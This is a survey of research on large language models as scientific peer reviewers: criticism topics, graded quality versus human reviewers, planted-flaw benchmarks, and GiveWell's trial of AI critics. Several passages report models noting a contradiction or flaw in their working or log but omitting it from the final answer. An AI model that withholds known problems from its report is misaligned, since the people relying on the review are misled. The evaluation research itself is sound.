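Criticism can also be sorted by topic. For *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, review 1,441 papers from two machine-learning conferences. They grouped its criticisms and those of the human reviewers into eight themes. Technical implementation was the most common theme for both, accounting for 31 percent of the model's criticisms and 24 percent of the human ones. They differed most on presentation, which accounted for 24 percent of the human criticisms and only 5 percent of the model's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini criticises presentation less because it can make sense of badly written text.

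The pattern holds for other models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve, including the larger and more recent GPT-5.4, on 898 papers. Nearly all of them criticised clarity less than people did, GPT-5.4 by 15 percentage points. Several criticised reproducibility more, meaning whether a paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work. The prompt may have encouraged this by naming reproducibility as a dimension to assess. Criticising clarity less left room to question the papers' premises, but much of that room seems to have gone to technical detail and documentation.

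The words that recurred in GPT-5-mini's criticisms included "assumption", "hyperparameters" (settings that researchers choose before training a model) and "computational". A word count can't separate objections to assumptions that a paper states openly from the discovery of something the researchers took for granted. Machine-learning papers often state their assumptions, for example that a theorem holds only if the data points are independent, and Zhu and colleagues list "Strong assumptions and scope" as a typical weakness under theoretical analysis.

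Another of the eight themes, the quality of the problem statement, comes closest to criticism of the choice of question. It includes complaints that a paper's motivation is unclear. A reviewer who makes this complaint is saying that the introduction doesn't explain why the question matters, not that the researchers should have asked a different one.

Novelty is a separate matter, since a new idea can still depend on a false assumption. Fewer than 5 percent of the weaknesses GPT-5-mini listed concerned a lack of novelty, and the same was true of human reviewers. In *PRISM*, Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026) examined all statements about novelty, including praise, in reviews that people and five specialised AI systems wrote of 600 papers. Human reviewers called the work novel in 62 percent of these statements, compared with 83 percent for a system called SEA and 41 percent for another, DeepReview.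 DeepReview was the only one of the five systems that searched the literature, which may partly explain its lower figure. These percentages are rough, because when researchers audited the extraction step, only 42 percent of the statements it had picked out were judgments of novelty.

Instructions can easily change how harsh a model is. GPT-5-mini gave 8 out of 10 to half of the papers from one conference. When Zhu and colleagues told it to review like the most critical member of a top committee, the share of papers given an 8 fell to 7 percent, and 73 percent received a 6. They did not report whether its criticisms changed too. Judging from the expert prompt given to Gemma, a harsher reviewer could well keep making much the same criticisms.

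### Whether the criticisms are correct and important

Counting topics doesn't show whether the criticisms are any good. To assess their quality, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours grading 2,960 review items, each a single criticism of one aspect of a paper. The items came from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in physics, biology and medicine, published in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*.

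The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all leading models at the end of 2025. They read the version of each paper the authors posted before peer review, and could write up to five items per paper. Each could also read the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except the publishers' sites where it might have found the finished paper or its reviews.

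The scientists graded each item in three steps. They first decided whether its main point was correct and clear. If so, they rated its significance as 0, 1 or 2, where 2 meant an insightful point that would help improve the paper. If the item scored at least 1, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Average over papers | Best human | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Worst human |
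|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| Significance of correct items (0 to 2) | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.56 | 1.30 |
| Enough evidence | 92.2% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 89.5% | 89.7% |
| Correct, highly significant and well supported | 48.2% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 50.2% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but its correct points were more important, and it scored higher on the combined measure. The other two models performed about as well as the best human. This is a strong result, especially because the human reviewers were chosen by journals that can attract good ones.

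The models' five-item limit complicates the comparison with human reviewers. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter test for the models, but it could also have helped the models. The prompt asked for the most significant criticisms, while human reviewers wrote nearly nine items on average and were free to point out typos. A reviewer who keeps only the best five points will usually have a better average than one who lists everything.

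Significance is also the grade the scientists agreed on least. When two of them graded the same item, they agreed on its correctness 86 percent of the time and on its significance 60 percent of the time. The significance advantage appeared for all three models, so it probably isn't due to which scientists graded which items, but the exact size of GPT-5.2's lead is less certain than it looks in the table.

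The researchers built PeerReview Bench, a 78-paper automated version of the test, to avoid another 469 hours of grading for every new model. An LLM decides whether each criticism is correct, highly significant and well supported. Precision here is the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that meet all three criteria, recall is the share of good human criticisms that the AI reviewer also raised, and F1 again combines the two.

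| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4, up to 15 items | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6 |

The last two rows concern the five-item limit. When GPT-5.4 was allowed more criticisms, it wrote about twice as many and its precision didn't fall, which suggests that the limit had not inflated the models' precision much.

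However, the automated judge seems lenient. It passed 89 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists passed 60 percent. The benchmark used newly written reviews and slightly fewer papers, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 29 points. PeerReview Bench may still rank models sensibly, but its precision figures probably overestimate how often a scientist would find a criticism worthwhile.

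Loc and colleagues measured how many serious flaws each reviewer found. Nobody knows every flaw in a paper, so they pooled the flaws that any human or AI reviewer had raised, had an LLM check each one against the manuscript, and used those that passed as the answer key. Human reviews caught 31 percent of the critical flaws, such as errors of method or faulty proofs. An AI system called Reviewer2 caught 64 percent, and the other four AI systems caught between 20 and 35 percent.

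A general-purpose model with a single prompt did at least as well as Reviewer2. On 60 of the papers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the newest models in any of these studies, caught 69 percent of the critical flaws. This way of scoring favours reviewers that raise many flaws, because any valid flaw a reviewer raises is added to the answer key and then counts as one that reviewer caught. But raising more flaws would not have been enough on its own, because they also had to pass the check. Reviewer2 also still came first when two other LLMs judged instead.

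### What people and models each miss

About 26 percent of the AI criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study did not resemble anything in the human reviews. The scientists judged 82 percent of these to be correct, nearly the same as for the AI criticisms that had a human counterpart. They rated 58 percent of them highly significant, compared with 64 percent of those with a counterpart.

Some criticisms came from work that human reviewers seldom have time for. When the scientists commented on the strengths of AI reviews, they most often mentioned statistics and methodological rigour (45 of 132 comments), followed by reading the authors' code (28). In a paper on using neural networks to calculate how electrons behave in solids, GPT-5.2 noticed that an equation did not match the algorithm described, and used the code to show why the difference mattered. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist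 who graded the criticism was impressed and admitted to not reading code regularly, because it takes so long.

Human reviewers also miss a lot. A second human reviewer raised only 26 percent of the points in a first reviewer's report, and a single AI reviewer raised 27 percent. By that measure, adding one AI reviewer is much like adding another person, but this doesn't hold for three AI reviewers because the models repeated each other more than people did. When every criticism from one model was paired with every criticism from another, about 21 percent of the pairs made the same point about the same part of a paper, compared with about 3 percent for two people. Together, the three models commented on the parts of the paper addressed by 83 percent of the human criticisms, but they made the same criticism in only 46 percent of cases.

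That last gap matters for framework challenges. A model and a cardiologist could both comment on how the heart-drug pilot defines an effective drug. The model's comment might be that the 70 percent cut-off is arbitrary, and the cardiologist's that suppressing beats may not save lives. A tool that checked only whether both comments were about the same passage would count them as agreeing.

The social sciences offer a similar comparison. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers, mostly in economics and policy, and publishes their reports. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 45 of these papers to GPT-5 Pro with the same instructions the experts had received. The model's overall ratings agreed with an individual expert's about as well as two experts' ratings agreed with each other. The rank correlations were 0.44 and 0.43, where 1 means identical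 rankings and 0 means no relationship.

AI and human reviewers can give a paper similar ratings but criticise different things. For 14 papers, the researchers had a related model, GPT-5.2 Pro, list the key issues, and compared its list with the experts'. It found nearly everything the experts had raised on some papers but missed important objections on others. People need to check even the good results, because GPT-5.2 Pro also judged the matches, and a match score of only 30 percent was enough to count an expert's concern as covered.

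### Missing the customs of the field

The most common complaint about the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study was that they didn't know what was normal in a field. This accounted for 54 of the 260 comments on weaknesses. Another 46 were about excessive or irrelevant demands.

For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper by the LHCb collaboration, which runs an experiment at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. The physicists had fitted a curve to their data and fixed some of its parameters using simulations. GPT-5.2 objected that they had not published the parameter values or the full statistical model, so outsiders could not reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the information was missing but called the comment "irrelevant" for this paper, explaining that CERN keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to release it except in special cases.

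The LHCb paper contains no internal error by the working test, because it meets its field's standards. GPT-5.2 could have turned its complaint into a framework challenge by questioning the assumption that checks inside a collaboration are good enough to replace checks by outsiders. It supplied part of the consequence by pointing out that the measured result depends on the fixed parameters, but it gave no reason to think that the internal checks fail. Instead, it treated the practice of an entire field as an omission by one group of authors.

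The expert's reply shows that the practice is normal but doesn't settle whether it is good. A cardiologist in the 1980s could likewise have said that using extra heartbeats as an end point was normal. It is therefore hard to know whether insiders' judgments are a fair measure of this kind of criticism. Here, though, the expert had a good case, because GPT-5.2 gave no sign that it knew the practice was a custom, and an AI reviewer that objects to every custom it doesn't recognise would overwhelm authors with complaints.

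In another 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that a model had said something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a study that projected future air pollution in China from the output of climate models. It objected that the projections could be too low because these models are known to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. The objection had all the parts of a framework challenge, with an assumption (that the models' pollution figures are accurate), a reason to doubt it and a consequence, but the study had not made that assumption. It had adjusted the figures to match real measurements, and described the procedure over several lines with its own equation.

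Kim and colleagues blame such mistakes on limited memory. An agent that reads a paper, its supplements, its code and search results can run out of room and then replace earlier material with a summary that may lose details. This is especially damaging for framework challenges, because a reviewer who says that a study never tested an assumption has to be sure that the test isn't anywhere in the paper.

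### How these studies would score a framework challenge

None of these studies counts framework challenges separately. The illustrative comment on the heart-drug pilot, a request for evidence that suppressing extra beats saves lives, is a useful test case.

Yang and colleagues would presumably have classed it as conceptual and given it a high score for argument. But a well-argued complaint that a paper adds little to existing theory would get the same labels. Some framework challenges could also be classed as procedural, such as an objection to a standard way of measuring something. So the 37.9 percent is neither a count of framework challenges nor a reliable upper limit on them.

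In Kim and colleagues' study, the scientists would first have had to judge the comment correct. Their instructions told them to mark an item incorrect if they had even slight doubt about any part of its main point. That rule is sensible for a claim about what a paper contains, but strict for a doubt about something nobody has tested yet. A specialist who shared the field's confidence in suppression might have marked the comment incorrect and never scored its significance.

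Loc and colleagues check each flaw against the manuscript, and the pilot's manuscript would have shown that the pilot did what it set out to do. Their checker also rejects unreasonable requests, which could include asking for a large trial that counts deaths when reviewing a one-year pilot. In the comparison by Klotzbücher and colleagues, the comment would have counted in the model's favour only if the human experts had also made it.

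A high score for significance doesn't help identify framework challenges either. The scientists gave the top rating to any insightful criticism that would improve a paper, including one that pointed out a serious internal error. For example, GPT-5.2's criticism that the equation and the algorithm didn't match was valuable, but correcting the text would fully resolve it. Criticisms like this could account for most of GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewers. This is plausible because the scientists emphasised statistics, code and consistency between sections, but nobody has sorted the 2,960 items to find out.

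The best available evidence on framework challenges is therefore indirect. AI reviewers raise conceptual objections, but these make up a somewhat smaller share of their criticisms than of people's, and prompting at least one weak model to raise them did not increase that share much. AI reviewers are good at checking a study against general standards of method, but they often don't know which departures from those standards a field has accepted. This gap in their knowledge could lead them to question customs that insiders no longer notice, although in the LHCb case it led to a complaint with no reason behind it.

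Human reviewers may not provide a consistent benchmark for the deepest kind of challenge, which is whether the research question was worth studying. The Unjournal's experts rate something close to this when they score each paper's relevance to global priorities. The rank correlation between two experts' ratings was only 0.13 for relevance, compared with 0.40 for how well the evidence supports the claims.

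## Do AI reviewers notice a false premise planted on purpose?

AI reviewers often notice a wrong number or broken equation planted in a paper. Their results vary more, and are mostly worse, when the fault is in the paper's reasoning or premises. Some of that drop may be due to the models, because several of the tests that come closest to planting a false premise used older or smaller ones, and no single model was used in all the tests. Tests with planted faults also give no credit for challenging an assumption that the whole field wrongly shares, and better models won't change that.

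### Changing one thing

Planted flaws can test AI reviewers as well as train them. A researcher changes one thing in a text that seems sound, gives the altered text to an AI reviewer, and either checks whether the review mentions the flaw or compares it with a review of the original. Neither method requires experts to agree on a paper's faults.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes a benchmark of contradictions inserted into papers, points out that a reviewer can't find these artificial errors directly by searching the web. That is useful for testing how carefully a reviewer reads, but less useful for testing framework challenges, because the evidence against an assumption is usually outside the paper.

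### Errors with a location

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) uses the most local flaws. It planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign on a minor term, and a blatant one an equation whose units make no sense. A blatant citation error reverses what a cited paper concluded. This comes closest to a false premise, because the study then relies on a finding that the cited paper didn't make.

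The researchers gave three leading models from the first half of 2026 either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions.

| Planted errors found | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
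| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Citation errors in astrophysics were much harder to find. GPT-5.5 found only 18 percent of them with the detailed instructions. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, found 47 percent because it has to fetch and read the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have fetched the same papers but never did. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 found 58 percent of the citation errors without fetching anything, apparently because it could recall that literature better. An AI reviewer meant to check what a study relies on therefore needs a step that forces it to fetch and read the sources, at least in fields whose literature it can't recall well.

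These results also cast doubt on training with planted flaws. The small detector from *PaperAudit-Bench*, which was trained this way, found less than 3 percent of the errors in either field.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) aimed to plant more damaging errors. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 to list the main claims of papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. For each claim, the model then rewrote part of the paper so that the claim no longer held. The error had to be a conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and could be detected from the paper alone. A single change can affect several passages. For example, changing what an algorithm is meant to optimise can make a later statement about its complexity wrong.

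Xi and colleagues then removed the easy errors. In one step, they had a fresh copy of the model that altered a paper search for the error, and they discarded the error if the copy found it. Only 7 percent of GPT 5's errors remained after this filtering, compared with 39 percent of Gemini's. The final benchmark has 713 altered copies of papers with one error each. Some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model.

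The researchers told five models to list up to ten suspicious passages per paper, with the most serious first. GPT 5 did best, listing the planted error for 39.1 percent of the copies, but it ranked the error first only 9 percent of the time. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 listed it for 35.2 percent of the copies, and Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each listed it for between 20 and 23 percent.

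All five models date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. The benchmark consists of errors that a strong model had already missed, so the scores were bound to be low and do not mean that GPT 5 overlooks 60 percent of the serious errors in ordinary papers. However, the scoring was generous in giving a model credit for pointing to the right passage even if it didn't explain what was wrong, since a challenge to a paper's framework needs a reason.

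### Conceptual errors and missing text

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested a wider range of faults in ten psychology papers. The 62 types of fault included problems with causal inference, generalising from the sample and construct validity (whether a test measures what the researchers say it measures). Models found the first batch of errors too easily, so Litvak made the errors harder to find by deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

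In June 2026, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors in the final set, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52. Litvak quotes a rate close to GPT-5.5's, 71.6 percent, for the best configuration in a similar University of Chicago test. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments unrelated to the 100 errors were false alarms.

Refine.ink, a commercial tool, caught 57 of the 100 errors. It was among the best at finding errors in statistics, study design and internal consistency, but among the worst on causal inference and generalisation. This fits the idea that tools check procedures better than premises, but the 100 errors were spread over 62 types, so there were very few of each.

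When Litvak pooled the findings of every system, they covered 93 of the 100 errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. One paper, for example, no longer said that its authors had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure they took. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

Omissions resemble framework assumptions more than altered numbers do, because both require the reviewer to notice something the paper doesn't state. But a reviewer shouldn't demand every statement a paper could have included. Plenty of sound papers don't mention advance registration, so its absence may not have looked unusual.

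For *SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark, specialists wrote realistic research texts, planted a few conceptual errors in each, and explained why each error was wrong. The errors had to be plausible in context and have serious consequences. In an invented example based on the reading-app study, the writer states that pupils chose how often to use the app, but later attributes the gap between heavy and light users to the app. Each sentence sounds reasonable, and only a reader who works through the argument will see that keen readers may have used the app more.

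GPT-5.4 found 62 percent of the errors on average. When a single false positive disqualified a run, its score fell to 10 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45 percent. Gemini had found far fewer errors than GPT-5.5 in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues. So the ranking of reviewers depends heavily on the penalty for false positives, and a model that finds many flaws may do so partly by raising many objections.

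A second paper on the benchmark, also called *SciReview*, lists the kinds of error that its designers excluded, including rewritten definitions that leave the text coherent. Excluding these makes sense if a reader must be able to prove the error from the text, but it removes the cases closest to a false framework assumption. For example, the heart-drug pilot defined an effective drug as one that suppresses extra heartbeats, and everything in the study was consistent with that definition.

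### Claims that no longer follow from the results

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, looked at the links between a paper's results, its conclusions and its overall finding. They had GPT-4o mini map these links in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing, and then break one of them in each altered copy. There were three ways to do this:

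- **Change the finding.** The model turned a correlation into a cause, swapped a cause and its effect, or dropped a condition on which the finding depended.
- **Change the conclusion.** The model added a result that the experiments had not produced. One paper reported that a training method raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 5 percent, and the altered copy also mentioned "an even greater improvement of 7%".
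- **Change the result.** The model weakened or reversed a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

All of these are internal errors in the step from results to claim. But the first kind affects a paper's causal explanation, which also contains many framework assumptions.

Dycke and Gurevych compared 391 damaged copies of papers with 540 that had only harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. A reviewer that noticed the damage should have commented more on soundness, made fewer positive statements and given a lower score. They tested twelve AI reviewers, based on models such as GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. None reacted significantly more to the damage than to the harmless changes on any of the three measures.

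To show that their measures worked, the researchers built an artificial reviewer that always noticed the planted flaw. It reworded an existing review, added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The measures easily detected the difference, but this check was easier than the real task because the artificial reviewer kept the rest of its review much the same. Real AI reviewers changed many of their points even after a harmless edit. For the least stable reviewer, only about a quarter of the points in two such reviews appeared in both. That much random variation could hide an occasional comment about the planted flaw, so the experiment shows only that any reaction was small compared with the noise.

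*ProReviewer* later checked whether reviews of 115 of the damaged papers listed the planted flaw as a weakness. Three reviewing systems built on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from 2026, mentioned it in 15, 19 and 21 percent of cases. The ProReviewer model, which is much smaller and trained to keep a log of claims and evidence, mentioned it in 27 percent.

When the finding was damaged, the three larger systems caught the error in only 9 or 10 percent of cases, compared with ProReviewer's 24 percent. Its developers found that reversed causes and effects were among the common reasons for failure. In some other cases, ProReviewer recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review. So although GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 are out of date, a much larger model still had the weakness that Dycke and Gurevych found. GPT-5.5 did far better on the errors that Zubeldia and Litvak planted, and it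 might do better here too.

### Flaws in a research plan

A grant proposal has no results to check, so a reviewer has to judge the applicants' assumptions about the planned work. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) obtained six real proposals to the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, all from one university's computer science department. They made 42 kinds of damaging change to the proposals. One cut the staff time in a budget from 40 percent of a post to 1 percent without changing the cost.

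The proposals were confidential, so the researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model they could run on their own machines. A review counted only if it criticised the specific change or an obvious consequence of it. The researchers told the judge models to ignore "vague or generic criticisms that could apply to any proposal".

Overall, the reviewers detected 21.2 percent of the changes. They did best on alignment, the fit between the proposal and what the funder had asked for, with an average detection score of 0.41 out of 1. They did worst on clarity, with a score of 0.06, and never detected that the researchers had removed the explanations of acronyms. Thorne and colleagues think the model filled in the meanings instead of flagging that they were missing.

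The alignment result may be weaker evidence than it looks that an AI reviewer can challenge the choice of question, because the researchers made those changes in the funder's call, not in the proposal. The reviewer had both documents, so it could notice the mismatch by comparing them, without judging whether the question was worth asking. Thorne and colleagues also suspect that the changes stood out because the model had learned what such calls normally look like.

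Changes to the expected impact required more judgment. For instance, the researchers replaced the people who were supposed to benefit with irrelevant groups, or removed the long-term outcomes. The model fully identified 10 of 236 such changes when it reviewed the whole proposal with a single prompt, and 71 of 233 when it reviewed a few sections at a time.

Thorne and colleagues also tried a council of five personas, including a "Methodological Sceptic" told to be especially critical of a proposal's assumptions. The council and the single prompt both had an average detection score of 0.17, compared with 0.29 for the section-by-section approach, which gave the model less text at once. One possible reason for the council's low score is that its chair gave less weight to unusual comments when it merged the reviews, so a correct objection raised only by the sceptic would have counted for less.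 A stronger model might make better use of the personas.

### Premises that contradict each other

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest case, a short question with a premise that can't be right. In its example, a library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10 percent are in German and the rest are in Spanish. The question then adds that 20 percent are in German, and asks how many are in Spanish. A model that ignores the contradiction answers 20 if it uses the first figure and 15 if it uses the second.

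The researchers define a valid critique as text that identifies a specific flaw in the premises and clearly explains it. Pointing out that the question gives two different shares for German books would qualify, but just calling the question confusing would not. The definition covers two parts of a framework challenge, the premise and the reason to doubt it, but doesn't require the model to say what would change if the premise were false.

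The benchmark has 1,200 mathematics problems of varying difficulty. Some contain a direct contradiction like the one about the library, and others a false inference from several premises. The rest supply working that contains a mistake, and ask the model to continue from it or to answer a related question. Each problem comes in a sound version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises for errors. Li and colleagues tested 15 models in May 2025, including these:

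| Model | Flaws reported without being told to check | Flaws reported when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the exact rates are a weak guide to what a current model would do. The gap between the columns is more interesting, because o4-mini could identify about three quarters of the flaws but almost never reported them unless asked. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, identified a contradiction in their working but left it out of the answer. ProReviewer did the same with some of the errors in its log.

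It isn't obvious which column is the better guide to AI reviewers. They resemble the models that were told to check, because their job is to find fault, but a general request for a review doesn't tell them to examine the premises. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws when asked to review a paper and did better when asked to look for errors. The effect of the detailed instructions on Claude and Gemini in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues also suggests that explicit instructions help. Developers who want a reviewer to question premises should therefore ask for that explicitly and make sure its findings reach the final review.

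### What the answer key leaves out

All these tests compare a reviewer's criticisms with a list of known flaws. Whoever writes the list has to treat the original text as sound. That causes a lot of trouble if the original depends on a false assumption that everyone in the field shares, including the person who plants the flaws.

Imagine a better version of the reading-app study, with a proper comparison group and accurate figures. Everyone in this imaginary field believes that children who learn to read faster also understand more, and everyone is wrong. A researcher plants one flaw by changing the gain reported in the summary from 7 points to 12. An AI reviewer then makes three criticisms:

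| Criticism | Is it correct? | Is it in the answer key? | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary reports a gain of 12 points, but the table shows 7 | Yes | Yes | Planted flaw found |
| The study has no comparison group | No | No | False alarm |
| The gain may not help pupils understand more, because in two earlier trials faster readers understood no better | Yes | No | False alarm |

The score treats the last two criticisms alike, although one is a careless mistake and the other is the most important criticism the company could receive. A reviewer that reported only the wrong figure would have perfect precision and recall. If it added the correct challenge about comprehension, its precision would fall to 50 percent. Under *SciReview*'s strictest rule, the reviewer could fail the whole run unless somebody judged the extra criticism on its merits. Training a reviewer on such scores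 would teach it to leave out the challenge.

Researchers who build these tests know about part of the problem. Xi and colleagues warn that a model could lose credit if it finds a genuine error in the original paper instead of the planted one, which is one reason they used only peer-reviewed papers. Dycke and Gurevych also used accepted papers. They acknowledged that some might be unsound, and relied on averaging over many papers to deal with these.

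Neither precaution helps with an assumption that the whole field shares. Peer reviewers from the field probably share it, so their approval is no evidence that it is true. Averaging can't remove it either, because it affects every paper in the same way. In Dycke and Gurevych's design, a reviewer that questioned the assumption in both the original and the damaged copy would neither gain nor lose, because the two comments would cancel out in the comparison.

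Zubeldia and colleagues also checked the objections that reviewers raised to unaltered papers. Their judges classed each objection as confirmed, false or ambiguous, and for most systems fewer than 10 percent were clearly false. This check keeps a real miscalculation found in the original from being counted as a false alarm. It helps less when a reviewer challenges the framework, because the first step removed points that were open to interpretation. The benchmark also excludes missing controls, significance and interpretive judgment, since these lack a clear right answer.

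The heart-drug pilot would have posed the same difficulty in the 1980s. A researcher could have planted a wrong response rate in it and listed that as the flaw, but would have had no grounds for listing the suppression hypothesis as false until the death counts from CAST were known. Backtests on cases like this one avoid the problem because the outcome is now known.

### Why failures are more informative than successes

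Planted-flaw tests are still useful for ruling reviewers out. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a reviewer that ignores broken logic under controlled conditions will also fail on real papers, while one that passes may still do badly on them. Similarly, a reviewer that can't notice when two premises contradict each other is unlikely to challenge an unstated one. Noticing the contradiction only requires comparing two statements on the page, whereas challenging an unstated premise requires working out what the study depends on, putting that into words and finding a reason to doubt it.

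An AI reviewer is unlikely to notice a planted false premise, but it may do so if it knows of a doubt from its training. GPT-5.5's results on machine-learning citations suggest that familiarity with a literature can make up for not checking the sources. A model might raise the well-known objection to surrogate end points in a paper on heart drugs but overlook a contradiction between the summary and a table. We can therefore most confidently expect a reviewer to miss a false premise when few people have written about the assumption. Drawing that conclusion also requires a fair test. o4-mini mostly failed to mention bad premises rather than failing to recognise them, which its 4 percent result alone would not have shown.

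Researchers could bring the method closer to testing for framework assumptions by deleting text, as Litvak did. Suppose the reading-app company had also tested comprehension and found that the pupils whose speed improved understood more. A researcher could remove every trace of that test from the paper and list the missing evidence in the answer key. The study would then assume something it had originally shown. Since the assumption would still be true, this would test whether a reviewer notices what a study depends on, not whether it can identify false assumptions. Even that may be hard, since the only errors every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions.

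## What happened when AI critics were used on real research?

In 2025 the nonprofit GiveWell had AI models criticise its research, and its staff found about one criticism in seven useful. GiveWell estimates how much good a dollar does when spent on health programmes in poorer countries, and uses these estimates to direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Users of two larger deployments, one at a conference and one on a public website, gave mostly favourable ratings, but those ratings are weak evidence of whether an AI reviewer can find a false assumption.

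### The GiveWell trial

GiveWell's staff began by giving a model one of their published reports and asking for critiques. Many of the answers repeated concerns already in the report, and others were irrelevant or exaggerated. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), which came out in January 2026, describes the procedure they settled on after that:

1. ChatGPT 5 Pro searched the academic literature on a programme and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages.
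2. Staff gave a model this summary, GiveWell's own report and internal documents, such as grant approvals and transcripts of calls with experts.
3. The model listed 20 to 30 possible critiques without filtering them.
4. It checked whether each one was already in the report, estimated how much it could change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and kept the best 15.
5. GiveWell's researchers read those and picked out the ones worth investigating.

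GiveWell's prompt included questions meant to produce less obvious objections, such as "What existing local solutions might this disrupt?" In a post inviting outside criticism, GiveWell said it had developed the prompt by trial and error and didn't know which parts helped.

Between May and September 2025, staff tried AI critics on research in six areas: water chlorination, treatment for malnourished children, syphilis screening in pregnancy, malaria vaccines, preventive malaria drugs for children, and insecticide-treated bed nets. They found ChatGPT 5 Pro more consistently useful than the other two models they tested, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

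About 85 percent of the AI critiques either seemed unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or misunderstood its work. By December 2025, staff had the impression that newer models had raised the share of useful critiques from 15 to around 30 percent, but they had not retested systematically.

Even the lower rate is cheap. Gathering the documents and running the prompts took about 15 minutes per area, and reviewing the output took about an hour. With 15 critiques, of which 15 percent are useful:

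75 minutes ÷ (15 × 0.15) = 75 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 33 minutes per useful critique

If 30 percent of the critiques are useful, that makes 4.5 useful critiques at about 17 minutes each, or roughly 75 minutes in total. For comparison, GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes an exercise in which about five staff spent two weeks full-time on each of four programmes. That is roughly 400 hours per programme, more than 300 times the 75-minute total.

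The 33 minutes does not include the time spent developing the prompt or the time needed to check whether a critique is right, which could take weeks. "Useful" meant only that a researcher thought the point was worth looking into, and GiveWell did not expect the critiques to lead to major changes in its grants.

### What the AI found that GiveWell had not considered

Across the six areas, the researchers identified 17 issues worth pursuing. They had already thought of 11 of them but had not put them in the documents the model received. One reader of GiveWell's post suspected that the models had picked these up from something else GiveWell had published, but Brendan Phillips of GiveWell replied that they weren't in its public writings on those topics. The 11 issues were therefore an accidental test with hidden answers, and they are decent evidence that the models can find real problems. On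 preventive malaria drugs, the AI also raised concerns about monitoring that a human team had needed several weeks to uncover.

The other six were new to GiveWell, an average of one per area. Here they are sorted by the five levels of criticism, from calculation to choice of question:

| New critique | Level | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Better housing may explain part of the fall in malaria credited to bed nets | Method | How much of the fall the nets caused |
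| Malnourished children would gain some weight without treatment | Method | How much of the gain the treatment caused |
| Floods make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine | Results to claim | The effect of chlorine in flood years |
| Where syphilis is rare, more of the positive test results are wrong | Results to claim | The cost and harm of needless treatment |
| Some syphilis drugs may be substandard or fake | Results to claim | The effect of treatment |
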